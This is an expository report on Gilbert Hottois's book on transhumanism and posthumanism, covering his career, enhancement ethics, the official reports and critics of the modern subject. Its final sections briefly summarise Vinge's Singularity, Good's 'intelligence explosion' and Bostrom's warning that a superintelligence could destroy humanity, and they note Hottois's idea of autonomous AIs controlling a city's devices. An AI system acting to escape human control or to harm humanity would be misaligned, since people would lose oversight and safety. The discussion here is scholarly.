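# Gilbert Hottois's "Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes" (2017)

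## Who was Gilbert Hottois, and what is the book about?

Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) was a Belgian philosopher of technology and bioethicist who taught at the Université libre de Bruxelles. *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, published in Paris by Vrin in 2017, was the last new book of his lifetime. It deals with transhumanism, roughly the view that people should be free to use technology to raise their physical and mental capacities without a fixed limit, and with the looser family of ideas called posthumanism. Hottois wanted to know which of these ideas deserve philosophers' attention and which are prophecy, marketing or political creed.

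Quotations from the book come from three writers who quote it by page, not from a copy of the book. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, and Randriamananjanahary (2018), in *Gilbert Hottois, Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, reviewed it. The third writer, Jean-Noël Missa, was a student of Hottois who became his colleague and friend, and wrote about him in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"* (2021) and *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* (2022). The order and length of the chapters come from the publisher's table of contents. Two earlier lectures, *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (2013) and *Visages du trans/posthumanisme à la lumière de la question de l'humanisme* (2015), help with the arguments because they cover much of the same ground. The translations from French and Spanish are this report's own.

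### From science fiction to bioethics

Hottois became absorbed in science fiction novels at ten or twelve, and in previously unpublished notes that Missa prints, he traced both his adolescent imagination and his later criticism of philosophers to them. He studied Romance philology in Brussels from 1963 to 1967. (Missa writes that he started in 1973 at seventeen, but Hottois was born in 1946; the notes give the right years.) He then turned to philosophy, which disappointed him. In his first published article, a 1972 open letter about a book by one of his teachers, he complained that Marxist strategy took the natural human body as given and left out any "concrete" transformation of people and their needs.

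Hottois developed this complaint in his 1976 doctoral thesis, which its title describes as an essay on the causes, forms and limits of the "inflation of language" in contemporary philosophy. He argued that English-speaking, German and French philosophers had withdrawn into language because they could not or would not think about a world that research was physically remaking. His hypothesis was that philosophy had shut out "techno-science", and with it "the cosmos with its transhuman possibilities". According to Missa, Hottois used "transhuman" to express how brief and provisional the human species looks on a cosmic scale. He was not yet referring to any movement.

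Hottois used the word "technoscience" for modern science, which he saw as inseparable from technical action. In the encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*, he argued that contemporary research is "physically manipulative, interventionist, and creative" from the start, rather than a description of nature that engineers later apply. One of his examples is the line of transgenic mice that laboratories have used since the 1980s to study how certain cancers begin. These mice are both a theoretical model and a practical tool, and they are patented as if they were inventions, even though they are alive. They were central to a conflict between the European Union and the United States over the patenting of living organisms.

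In the same entry Hottois dated the first important use of the word to the title of his own 1978 article on ethics and "techno-science", though Missa's quotation from the thesis puts it two years earlier. In another essay, *Technoscience*, Hottois recalled "the period when I first thought it up". Others soon used the word differently. Jean-François Lyotard tied it to capitalism and the dream of mastering nature, and Bruno Latour used the plural to stress that science is thoroughly social and political. *Toward a philosophy of technosciences* records that in French the word is now mostly a reproach for science contaminated by management and capitalism. Hottois never meant it as a reproach. He was interested first in what research can do to things, including people, and then in who profits from it.

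*Le signe et la technique* (1984), the book that made his name, recasts the thesis as an opposition between giving things meaning through signs and operating on them through technique. When people apply signs to themselves, they produce definitions, images and values, whereas applying technique to themselves produces prostheses and mutations. From this Hottois drew the idea of a *species technica*. On this view, humanity has no fixed essence but is a "plastic knot" of possibilities that nobody can anticipate because they are technical.

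Hottois argued that people cannot steer human evolution because they cannot know beforehand what each trial would do to them. Even the inventions that today's research will lead to are hard to foresee, and later ones will rest on layers of knowledge that do not exist yet. He therefore mocked the futurologist Alvin Toffler for inviting humanity to take conscious charge of its own evolution. He called the experience of this open and unreadable future "black transcendence". His later impatience with transhumanist prophets grew out of this view, which he held some years before he had heard of any of them.

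Hottois had already told much of this as a story in his novel *Species Technica*. He wrote it in about two weeks over the Easter holidays of 1981, feeling that he had nothing further to say as a philosopher. Its hero, André Gillian, is a Brussels philosopher whose cautious support for using technology to surpass the human earns him an invitation to a research institute in Andalusia. The scientists there are secretly building humanity's successor, a network of computers coupled to human nerve tissue. Gillian discovers that they have used his son's brain for it and tries to destroy the network, but his captors use technical means to drive him mad. A publisher's reader found the manuscript too conceptual for a popular series, and it was not published until 2002.

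By then Hottois had spent years on more immediate matters. *Le signe et la technique* is largely about what will have become of humans in a million years, a question he thought no one could answer. In a second book of 1984, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, he asked instead what we are going to make of human beings, which we do have to answer. He set aside two simple answers, trying everything that is technically possible and preserving natural humanity as it is. He preferred trying some things, under criteria still to be settled. His most important criterion was that people should keep their moral sense, the feeling that human beings have value.

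A Belgian secretary of state then asked Hottois to provide a secular voice for a national bioethics conference planned for 1987, since only the Catholic universities had studied the subject in depth. He accepted. In 1986 he co-founded a bioethics research centre in Brussels. He sat on Belgium's national advisory committee on bioethics from 1996 to 2010 and also served on the European Commission's ethics group for science and new technologies. Committee work suited his preference for pragmatic agreement, in which people settle on common rules without having to share the beliefs behind them and can reopen the matter later.

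Hottois's return to transhumanism began almost by accident, when Missa sent him written questions for the 2002 edition of the novel. One was about the transhumanist movement, and Hottois replied that he had not known it existed. He immediately recognised his own questions in it. He shared Missa's impression of a certain naive optimism, and thought the prospects were more ambivalent, distant and slow than the transhumanists suggested, but he allowed that the transhumanists might turn out to be "the true idealists of tomorrow". His readers disagree about whether he ended up as one of them.

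### Natural cyborgs and black boxes

In the third chapter of the 2017 book, Hottois draws on the philosopher and cognitive scientist Andy Clark to support, in more everyday terms, the idea that humans are a technical species. According to Deprez, he concludes that humans are cyborgs by nature and that language is one technique among others, not what lifts humanity out of the animal condition. The steps of the argument are easiest to follow in the 2015 lecture.

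Hottois takes the example of a stick from Clark's paper *Reinventing Ourselves*. Someone who feels the way with a stick soon senses objects at its far end, as if the arm had grown longer. An ordinary tool stays outside the user, who pictures it and decides what to do with it, but a tool that the body has incorporated becomes transparent in use. The nervous system reorganises itself, along with the body schema, the brain's working sense of where the body is and what it can reach. Clark contrasts an agent who merely uses a tool with one who is "literally extended or augmented". He applies the same idea to thinking and feeling. A person with a memory implant would draw on it as naturally as people now draw on habits of reasoning they learned at school.

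None of this requires electronic implants. Clark (2000), in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, wrote that his aim was less to guess what we might become than "to better appreciate what we already are". In a passage from his later book, quoted by First Things in *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, he writes that the human mind has not been confined to the "biological skinbag" since someone uttered "the first meaningful words". Clark sees words as artifacts that people developed early on to solve problems, and as a "seed-technology" from which others grew. He holds that brains and language shaped each other.

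This view understandably appealed to Hottois because it challenged a long tradition among philosophers and theologians of treating language as the divine Word or the vehicle of an immaterial reason. If language is a tool, however fine, it loses that rank, and a philosophy that deals only in language seems to overuse one instrument. But the view fits poorly with his earlier work, since in 1984 he had treated sign and technique as opposites, and now he treated the sign as a technique. In the lecture he partly acknowledges this, saying that the view of language has shifted towards physical instruments, but he insists that language still performs operations on oneself and on others that no other technology can yet match.

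Hottois agreed less with Clark about the smart city. Clark imagines surroundings that adapt to each inhabitant until it is hard to say where the person stops and the world begins, and Hottois found him "excessively confident" about it. The connected devices are black boxes to ordinary users, who do not know how they work, what else they can do, how they might fail, or which state or company controls them. The devices also watch their users constantly. Hottois suspected that as the devices become easier to use, they become harder to understand.

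Clark replies that people do not know how their own nerves and muscles lift an arm either, yet they can still lift it. That answers the worry about ignorance but not the one about control, since no government or firm controls anybody's arm from a distance. Clark knows about this danger and judges that the benefits will outweigh it, but Hottois, in 2015, was less sure.

### What the words mean

Hottois's working definition in the same lecture is that transhumanism encourages individuals to enhance their physical, cognitive and emotional capacities voluntarily, indefinitely and through material technologies. Enhancement here means improving a capacity beyond or apart from healing. Because it is voluntary, transhumanists want the opposite of the totalitarian breeding programme in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The technologies are material in that they include drugs, implants and genetic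 changes, whereas older humanists relied on schooling and better institutions. "Indefinitely" means that enhancement has no final stage at which humans are finished and perfect.

The word "transhumanism" goes back to Aldous's brother, the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced it in 1957 in the opening essay of *New Bottles for New Wine*. He wanted a name for the belief that the species as a whole could transcend itself, "man remaining man". The book closes with an essay on "evolutionary humanism", and Hottois noticed that the index entry for "transhumanism" lists pages of that essay where the word never appears. He concluded that the new term was shorthand for the older one. Hottois also found the word in a 1951 lecture that Huxley reprinted in the same book. That would be its first use, unless Huxley added the word when he prepared the volume.

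Huxley's transhumanism has surprisingly little technology in it for a present-day reader. He wrote a great deal about science, especially biology, but almost nothing about techniques other than traditional ones and eugenics. He wanted to use the techniques of education and spiritual development, and he complained that most people use only a fraction of their mental powers. Hottois's explanation is that almost no technical means of transforming a human being existed until the middle of the twentieth century. Only Huxley's comparison of the coming change to the difference between us and Peking Man suggests that bodies and genes would change too. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had written of a "Transhumain" in a 1950 text, but in his scheme God takes over where technology stops, and Hottois thought present-day transhumanists owe far more to Huxley.

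"Posthumanism" has a less settled meaning. Deprez lists three uses: a synonym for transhumanism, a later state of humanity that has nothing in common with ours, and a postmodern attempt to think from a non-human standpoint. Hottois writes "trans/posthumanism" when he means the whole loose group of ideas.

### The book

Hottois had published a first version of the project by 2014, a short book called *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme?*, and he presents the 2017 book as a deepening of it. Between the two, he co-edited an encyclopedia of trans/posthumanism and published an article, *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015), in which he set short-term prophecy aside and treated transhumanism as a possible new philosophy built around technology and evolution. Some citations and library catalogues date the 2017 book to 2018.

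The philosopher Jean-Yves Goffi explains the book's approach in his preface, where he says that one should study transhumanism "for itself and not as the symptom of something else" (p. 8). French readers would have recognised this as a criticism of the philosophers who had written on transhumanism before Hottois, who, as Deprez notes, tended to treat it as a relapse into gnostic dualism or as the digitisation of life. Hottois describes his approach as philosophical, "neither historical nor socio-political" (p. 18), though he draws on both perspectives. He writes near the end that he was interested in the ideas, and that "thinking does not mean adhering" (p. 286).

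The disclaimer is not entirely accurate, because history and politics fill more than a hundred pages. Chapter 1 covers the ancestry that transhumanists claim for themselves, from Condorcet through Darwin and Nietzsche to Max More, who led the "extropian" branch of the movement in the 1990s. Hottois then places transhumanism among the philosophical schools, especially utilitarianism, pragmatism and materialism, before the chapter on the technical species and a long one on the ethics of enhancement. Chapter 5 spends ten pages on art that experiments with the body. Chapter 6 is about justice, inequality and regulation, and chapter 7 is about American and European official reports on "converging technologies", the meeting of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Chapter 8 is by far the longest, at sixty-one pages. Its subject is posthumanism, but more than half of it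 covers the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds ours and the future becomes unforeseeable, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in almost every field.

Deprez expected some readers to want more on science fiction, which gets only a few pages in the book. When Hottois died in March 2019, he was working on a fuller study of the genre and an intellectual autobiography. Vrin published the study as *La science-fiction* (2022), with a preface by Missa. It covers the origin of the term, forerunners such as Lucian and Kepler, and the state of the genre around 2000.

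## How does Hottois separate philosophy from ideology?

Hottois did not always use "ideology" as an accusation, though the plural "idéologies" in the title of the 2017 book looks like one. In the 2015 lecture, he writes that Julian Huxley set out to build an ideology, and a footnote explains that he means the word in the neutral sense of "belief-system". Huxley wanted a set of beliefs that could absorb scientific knowledge and compete with both the traditional religions and Marxism, which he found too materialist and too hostile to the individual. He wanted these beliefs to remain hypotheses, as open to revision as the science they rested on. Later in the lecture, Hottois also calls transhumanism and posthumanism "ideologies" in a neutral tone while explaining how they differ.

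At other times Hottois uses the word as a reproach. Reporting the views of the literary critic Katherine Hayles, he writes of an "alienating" ideology that encourages hopes of immortality and groundless fears that posthuman beings will wipe us out or enslave us. In the introduction to the book (p. 18), which Deprez quotes, he complains of the "technolatrous, prophetic or commercial" rhetoric common in transhumanist writing and of the "easy indictments" it provokes from its opponents. Missa describes the same danger as a trans/posthumanism that is "ideological, militant and utopian".

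So a philosopher can hold an ideology in Huxley's sense without embarrassment. Hottois objected to a certain way of holding and promoting beliefs, which he found among both opponents and enthusiasts of enhancement.

### Four tests

Hottois does not list his criteria in the lectures, so the four tests below are reconstructed from the lectures and from passages of the book quoted by its reviewers and Missa.

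One test is the length of time a writer has in mind. Hottois opens the book's conclusions with a section on the long term (p. 287). In a sentence Missa quotes, he writes there that the very distant future will differ from us as much as we differ from Palaeozoic life (p. 295). At the end of the 2015 lecture, he complains that short-termism and prophecy are widespread in trans/posthumanist literature, citing speculation about a Singularity that is supposedly "near". On his old view that the future is unreadable, anyone who promises a result by a certain date claims to know more than is possible.

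One drawback of the test is that a writer who keeps to claims about the next million years runs very little risk of refutation, because nobody now alive can check them. If a prediction for 2045 fails, by contrast, everyone will be able to see that.

Hottois also asks whether the imagined future has a final state. In the 2015 lecture, he lists transhumanism's refusal of utopia among the ways it could enrich older humanisms. He thinks the dream of a perfect society implies an end of history or of evolution. His examples are the Resurrection and the classless society, which believers usually expected fairly soon. His definition of transhumanism already rules out such an end.

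Another test is whether people treat their beliefs as hypotheses or as revelations. Randriamananjanahary quotes the book's description of transhumanism as "a philosophy of technique and action" (p. 73). Such a philosophy studies what exists only to find out what is possible and desirable, and does not seek a final truth. According to Deprez, Hottois says several times that transhumanist questions need experiments as well as debate. This is why he gave so much space to people who experiment on themselves. Their results are modest compared with the promise of immortality, but they are real. The Australian artist Stelarc had an ear grafted onto his left forearm, and the British engineer Kevin Warwick had a chip put into his arm that let him open a door from a distance.

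Finally, Hottois separates argument from marketing. He wants to study the ideas that "deserve to be taken seriously by philosophers" (p. 286) by clarifying and evaluating them before taking a nuanced position. In the abstract of his 2015 article, he rejects "technophilic fascination reduced to a catalogue of prospective innovations". Deprez suspects that this is why the book presents Max More, who ran the cryonics company Alcor, as part of the movement's history and not as one of its current thinkers.

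Hottois thought a philosopher needed more than caution. In the 2015 lecture, he observed that many writers who share transhumanist ideas prefer to call themselves pragmatists or utilitarians. He found this prudent but thought they lost sight of how radical the questions are.

### Two American reports

The details here come from Hottois's 2013 lecture *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, which covers the main official reports discussed in the book's seventh chapter.

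*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* appeared in 2002, sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Its editors were Mihail Roco, an engineer who promoted nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion. They started from the premise that everything consists of atoms and molecules, so at the nanometre scale there is no absolute difference between inert, living and thinking matter. Hottois calls this the approach of a universal engineer. On this view, nature put humans together by more or less successful tinkering, so we may as well try to improve the result. The contributors discussed direct links between brains and machines for industry, research and combat, as well as exoskeletons and new sense organs that surgeons could implant.

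Hottois did not object to the materialism of Roco and Bainbridge's volume, but its gushing tone irritated him. They wanted the American government to act, so they acknowledged the risks without dwelling on them. They presented enhancement as a condition of economic competitiveness and military superiority, and gave one of the volume's six main sections to national security. Hottois also found in the volume a "technocratic" assumption that most psychological, social and ethical problems would have technical solutions.

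This looks like a clear case of marketing. But Hottois also quotes, in a footnote, the volume's argument that scientists should explore even "unreasonable ideas" because empirical testing can eventually separate the good ones from the bad. He admired something close to this in transhumanism.

The President's Council on Bioethics, appointed by George W. Bush, published *Beyond Therapy* in 2003. Its chairman was Leon Kass, known for the idea that repugnance can be a form of wisdom, and its members included the philosophers Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel. Hottois thought the report could be read as a reaction against the 2002 volume. The council discussed using biotechnology to obtain better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. On Hottois's account, it opposed all of these uses in the name of human nature and dignity, holding that medicine should only restore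 a natural or normal state and that people should accept genetic chance, ageing and death. Hottois saw a religious inspiration throughout the report.

Hottois concluded that the two reports were "frozen" in opposite kinds of one-sidedness. His complaints about prophecy and marketing do not apply to Kass and his colleagues, who did not promise results by any date and had nothing to sell. He objected instead that they treated human nature as settled.

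### The European replies

Experts replied to Roco and Bainbridge in two 2004 reports for the European Commission's research directorate. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann drafted one. His group wanted to widen "convergence" to include the social sciences and humanities, and summed up its position as engineering for the mind and the body, not of them. It would let engineers improve houses, cities and the countryside, but alter the human body and brain only for therapy. Social scientists and philosophers would accompany the research and help direct it towards European values.

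Hottois noted that this resembled his own notion of "accompanying" technoscience, set out in a 1996 book, but he thought Nordmann's group had diluted convergence until it lost its driving force. He also thought their humanism had caught up with Copernicus but not really with Darwin, because it had a place for history and hardly any for evolution. In a footnote he added that the European Union to some extent uses "ethics" to assert its own political identity.

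The second report, edited by the German artificial intelligence researcher Wolfgang Bibel, shared Nordmann's general outlook but was more speculative. Bibel's group imagined cities with an invisible network of intelligent devices and did not rule out conscious machines. Hottois saw a difficulty here for the whole European position. Putting technology into people is a move towards the transhuman, but putting more and more intelligent technology around them may lead to autonomous machines and to humans who depend on those machines completely. He thought both outcomes were reason to worry. This seems to be his best argument against Nordmann's formula, since it shows that leaving the body alone does not guarantee that people keep their independence.

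Hottois much preferred *Human Enhancement* (2009), which German and Dutch researchers wrote for the European Parliament. The researchers defined enhancement as any scientific or technological intervention in the body that aims to improve an individual's performance, rather than relying on the usual contrast with therapy. This let them distinguish treatments that only restore or prevent, therapies that also enhance, and enhancements with no therapeutic purpose. They pointed out that a competitive society can make normal behaviour look inadequate, so that people need a diagnosis to get a drug for it. The European Union was already funding research with possible uses beyond therapy, such as work on artificial hands and brain-computer interfaces.

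They recommended a "reasoned restrictive approach", with case-by-case decisions, and rejected both a total ban and laissez-faire. They called transhumanism an "ideology of extreme progress", but thought attempts to ridicule it as a "techno-cult" had been futile. They also warned against treating the movement as the churches' equal in the debate. Hottois accepted that it had far less influence than the churches, but replied that this did not make its questions less important.

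Of all the reports, Hottois liked this one best, because its authors tried to combine technological evolution with inherited ethical and social concerns. But it does rather badly on the test of time, because they also wanted to discourage the long-term visions that he thought philosophers should be discussing. He suspected that their restraint also protected a European story, Christian and socialist in tone, in which humanity progresses only through better institutions, relationships and surroundings.

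### Is the wish to enhance wrong in itself?

Case-by-case regulation does not address the objection that the desire for enhancement is the problem. Michael Sandel raised this objection in a 2009 collection edited by two transhumanists, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom. In the 2013 lecture, Hottois treats him as the most representative of the opponents.

Sandel would object to enhancement even if it were safe, cheap and available to everybody, which would remove the usual worries about risk and inequality. He thinks that our talents are in an important sense gifts, because we did not make them ourselves, and that recognising this "conduces to a certain humility". Trying to master human nature, he argues, destroys that humility and gives us far too much responsibility. Parents can now put a child's abilities down to luck, but if they could choose them, they would have to answer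 for their choice, or for deciding not to choose. Sandel admits that his view is partly a religious sensibility, but says that its resonance "reaches beyond religion". The point about responsibility does seem to work without religious belief.

Hottois reports two replies from the same collection. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that a wish for mastery is not bad in itself, because people can want mastery for a good purpose and use its results unselfishly. She adds that humility and acceptance are not always virtues, and she thinks the real problems are safety, justice and limited resources. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan agrees with Sandel that arguments about fairness do not show that enhancement is inherently wrong, but he rejects the idea of a gift. "Gifts require a giver," he writes, and he sees no plausible giver in nature. He asks whether we should be grateful for the extinction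 of the dinosaurs because it helped our species to appear, and why people should have to earn improvements, or happiness, through effort and suffering.

Caplan's reply works against the metaphor, but Sandel could drop the metaphor and keep much of his argument. A person can be modest about a talent because it came by chance, without thinking that anyone gave it to them. Kamm's reply is more fundamental, because to answer it Sandel must show that humility is good in this case. As Hottois reports them, neither Caplan nor Kamm answers the point about responsibility.

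Hottois sided with Kamm and Caplan. In the abstract of the 2013 lecture, he says that he will not return to people who reject enhancement absolutely for reasons that are "theological, metaphysical, irrational or false". He dismisses them too quickly, because a metaphysical reason is not necessarily false. Sandel makes no prophecies, sells nothing, and argued his case in a book whose editors disagreed with him, so he passes most of Hottois's tests for philosophy. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could show whether an open future is better than a life within accepted limits, so Hottois's own preference needs the same general kind of argument as Sandel's.

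### Is transhumanism a utopia?

The tests do not sort authors neatly into philosophers and ideologists either. By these tests, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, one of the movement's founding documents, is partly philosophical and partly ideological. In the 2013 lecture, Hottois notes that transhumanists expect to control ageing, abolish unwanted suffering and leave the Earth, and that the FAQ puts such changes within a few decades or a century. Its authors also call philosophies that accept death "dangerous, indeed fatal". But they reject dogmatism, include the dangers of technology in their definition of the subject, and warn that expectations based on human psychology may not hold for posthumans.

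The same is true of Huxley, even though Hottois used him to illustrate the neutral sense of "ideology". Huxley's transhumanism sounds more like a creed than a set of revisable hypotheses. He wrote that once enough people could truly say "I believe in transhumanism", the species would be on the threshold of a new existence, "consciously fulfilling its real destiny".

In the book, Hottois acknowledges a "utopian rhetoric" with "prophetic and millenarian accents" (p. 103), but Deprez reports that he repeatedly denies that transhumanism is a utopia. Hottois argues that transhumanists do not define the improved human in advance and do not expect improvement to end, so they envisage no final paradise.

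Deprez doubts that this describes the movement as it is. He cites Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google engineer, who predicts an immortal "human 2.0" for 2045, with tiny robots in place of organs, and Bostrom, who warns that an artificial superintelligence could destroy humanity in the relatively near future. Deprez asks how these differ from a utopian's visions or a religious believer's prophecies. He adds that transhumanists believe in indefinite progress and want to change the present accordingly, which he considers enough to make a utopia.

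Hottois and Deprez partly disagree because they define utopia differently. Hottois means a perfect state where change stops, whereas Deprez means a vision of the future that guides action now. Deprez's definition would make almost any ambitious political programme utopian, so Hottois has good reason to want a narrower one. But his answer does not help much with Kurzweil, who gives both a date and a description of what will have happened by then. Hottois's remark about the "near" Singularity suggests he would reply that Kurzweil's position is ideology. In that case, "transhumanism is not a utopia" applies to the transhumanism Hottois thinks worth defending, not to the whole movement.

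Bostrom's warning about extinction cannot be a utopia in the ordinary sense, because nobody hopes that it will come true. Hottois's point about open futures does not apply to it either, since extinction would be about as final a state as one can imagine. Whether the warning is prophecy depends on Bostrom's reasons and on whether he would change his mind if they failed. His belief that the danger may be close does not settle this, because there can be good evidence that a danger is close.

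French-speaking writers often used the label "utopia", which Hottois resisted. Bourgois (2017), in *De l'humain au posthumain*, called his subject a "controversial utopia". In the same year, the philosopher Francis Wolff published a book about three contemporary utopias. According to Rahli (2019), in *L'homme élargi*, these were transhumanism, animalism and cosmopolitanism, and only cosmopolitanism stayed within the limits of the human. Hottois did not object to utopian hope in fiction. In his last manuscript, which Missa quotes, he wrote that trans/posthumanist science fiction had revived both utopian hope and apocalyptic anxiety, and he named the novelists Greg Egan, Robert Sawyer and Iain Banks.

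The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier offers a more hostile reading in *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain* (2023). He argues that abolishing birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death would abolish the human. He compares transhumanists to the ancient gnostics, who thought the creation had failed and needed to be redone. In his view, people who await the Singularity as salvation want a rupture, which is the opposite of progress. His reading also challenges the argument about open futures, because if he is right, humanity could end even if evolution continued forever.

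The objection depends on the idea that mortality and weakness are essential to being human, which Hottois denied. It also depends on which transhumanists one reads. Besnier's examples include the French writer Laurent Alexandre, who warns that people who fail to keep up with artificial intelligence will become the "chimpanzees of the future". Hottois would probably have called this marketing and discussed a better author instead.

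## What does he make of posthumanism, the Singularity and superintelligence?

Both of the book's reviewers wanted more about posthumanism. Deprez finds that Hottois is relatively silent about it, and Randriamananjanahary suggests that a fuller treatment could fill a book of its own. Yet Hottois's longest chapter is called "Posthumains, posthumanismes". The table of contents helps to explain their complaint, because it shows that most of the chapter is about computers rather than cultural theory. Hottois gives five pages to the posthuman as an improved human being, and about fourteen to thinkers who use the word to criticise older ideas of what a person is. Another thirty-seven deal with what he calls an independent posthumanist current, whose subject is intelligence that outgrows its human makers.

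### Posthumans as better people

Many writers use "posthumanism" as a near-synonym of "transhumanism". In the 2015 lecture, Hottois's example is Bostrom's essay *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. In it, a posthuman is simply someone who has undergone some "extreme" enhancement, and the aim is "to become better people", for our own sake, for others and for non-humans. To Hottois, this suggests the familiar excellence of human capacities and virtues, reached by new technical means.

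Bostrom also hints at beings who would exceed anything people can now feel or conceive. He points out that many religious believers already expect to become something radically different after death, and think the change could be very good for them. The comparison shows that people can want such a change, but not that they would still be the same person afterwards. Believers can trust God to ensure that they would, while transhumanists can't.

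On this usage, a transhuman is someone on the way to becoming posthuman. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, read the word as short for "transitional human". In the 2013 lecture *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, Hottois describes the border between transhuman and posthuman as blurred and unpredictable. He treats the posthuman mainly as an admission of ignorance, because the change, whether sudden or gradual, may produce beings so far from our condition that we would have hardly any kinship with them. If he is right, detailed descriptions of posthumans miss the point of the word. He concludes that, in practice, people must keep watching and reassessing.

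### Critics of the modern subject

"Posthuman" can also have very little to do with enhancement. According to Schwerzmann's *Pourquoi nous (ne) sommes déjà (plus) posthumains*, posthumanist thinkers expose how Enlightenment humanism passed off one particular subject, the European man, as humanity in general. Hottois's main example of such criticism is Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), which contrasts a bad posthumanism with a good one.

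The bad one grew out of artificial intelligence and cybernetics, the post-war science of control and communication in animals and machines. Hayles traces it from the mathematician Norbert Wiener to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Its adherents see the individual as the owner of a body and a brain, reduce the brain to its cognitive functions, and reduce those functions to information. They also believe that information is immaterial and can run on any medium. It then seems to follow that a computer copy of a person would be that person and would never have to die. Hayles replies that information always exists in some material form, and that bodies are local and particular. She writes, "Embodiment can be destroyed, but it cannot be replicated."

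Hayles's reply doesn't rule out copying a mind. A text always needs paper or a screen, but it doesn't need one particular copy. She would also have to show that what matters about a person depends on details of one body that no copy could preserve. That may be true, but as Hottois notes, her analysis relies mainly on texts from popular science, sociology and science fiction. These can explain why people came to believe in disembodied minds, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the copying would work.

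Hayles's good posthumanism gives up the picture of a self-contained individual who freely wills his actions and owes society nothing for his abilities. She describes knowledge and decisions as spread across people and things, including intelligent machines. Humans have always been posthuman in this sense, even without implants, because the sovereign individual of liberal theory never existed. Her nightmare is a culture of "posthumans who regard their bodies as fashion accessories", and she dreams instead of a posthumanism that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being".

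Hottois called this "clearly anti-transhumanist", since transhumanists want to fight finitude, including death, by every technoscientific means. He was right about the conflict, but it comes only from Hayles's celebration of finitude. Her insistence on the body fits well enough with Clark's account of natural cyborgs, which Hottois largely accepted. Clark holds that embodiment is "essential but negotiable", and someone who agrees can still want a stronger or longer-lasting body. Celebrating finitude is a separate value judgement, which the dependence of minds on bodies doesn't support.

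In the book, Hottois takes seriously the copying of minds, which Hayles calls impossible. Deprez reports that Hottois stresses that this idea, which many people find outlandish, is "central in posthumanism" (p. 113), though that does not mean it would work.

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, has almost the opposite complaint. In a 2013 talk that Hottois discusses in the lecture, he argues that the usual visions of the posthuman change too little. His examples include J. D. Bernal, the British physicist who speculated in 1929 about rebuilding the human body, and Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, the researchers who introduced the cyborg in 1960. In both cases the body changes drastically while the reasoning mind stays as it was. Pickering says such cyborgs would "make Cartesian dualism true", because engineering would have separated the mind from the body. He calls this posthumanism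 teleological because it seems to be heading toward a known goal, in a direction set by the Enlightenment.

Pickering prefers an experimental posthumanism, which he finds in the fiction of Olaf Stapledon and Philip K. Dick. In their stories, perception, memory, emotions, bodies and social arrangements all change, in as many directions as species have taken in evolution. He prefers it partly because we might become "something more interesting and fun than we are today".

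This ought to have appealed to Hottois, who had argued since 1984 that nobody can anticipate what technique will make of humanity. He noticed the same leaning among transhumanists, who often hesitate between "improvement" and "transformation". Yet at the end of the lecture he lists postmodern experimentalism among the temptations to resist, along with nihilism and fatalism. He wants transhumanism to move towards the better, though without a final destination. The lecture doesn't really answer an objection Pickering could make, that "better" is a judgment by present-day humans and that sufficiently altered beings might judge differently.

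The book devotes two pages to Rosi Braidotti. In the lecture, Hottois reports that her *The Posthuman* (2013) describes life as organising itself into many temporarily stable forms. In her view, all of them deserve respect, and language and self-awareness do not give the human form a privileged place. Hottois found this more contemplative than experimental. He also observed that critics of the modern subject vary greatly in how much attention they pay to technoscience, and that some imagine posthuman diversity as mainly symbolic, cultural and social. This resembles his complaint in the 1970s about philosophers who withdrew into language.

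The debate over transhumanism has become more political since Hottois died. Herbrechter's *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, written after Donald Trump's return to office, argues that transhumanism is now in power through Elon Musk and other technology billionaires. Despite his tone, Herbrechter agrees with Hottois that technique has been part of human development from the beginning, and that transhumanists continue the humanist ambition to perfect mankind. But he concludes from this that humanism is part of the problem, whereas Hottois concluded that it needed updating. Since people can agree on transhumanism's humanist origins and still disagree about whether to support it, those origins are a poor argument for either side.

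### The Singularity

Hayles dismissed the fear of posthuman beings. The writers in the last and longest part of the chapter think that machines could surpass us, and some fear this. Hottois had touched on the possibility in the 2013 lecture, when he worried about surrounding people with intelligent technology. In a footnote, he wrote that a strong artificial intelligence, "conscious and therefore autonomous", leads towards the posthuman, or at least towards dehumanisation. Two years later, in a note on who might control a smart city's devices, he added autonomous AIs to the list of states and companies, calling this a "more science-fictional" hypothesis.

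The word "therefore" is questionable, because a program can pursue a goal and act without supervision whether or not it feels anything. Bostrom's warnings do not depend on machine consciousness.

Neither reviewer quotes from these thirty-seven pages, so Hottois's headings are the only evidence of how he treated the subject in 2017. They cover Vernor Vinge, the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom, in that order. His verdicts on the three thinkers remain unknown, but their own writings are available, and some of his opinions in the lectures are relevant to their arguments.

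Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction novelist, presented his paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person closely linked to a machine, or a biologically improved human.

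The core of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that we would then be unable to predict the future, because we can't work out what minds far beyond ours will do. He also doubted that anyone could prevent it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

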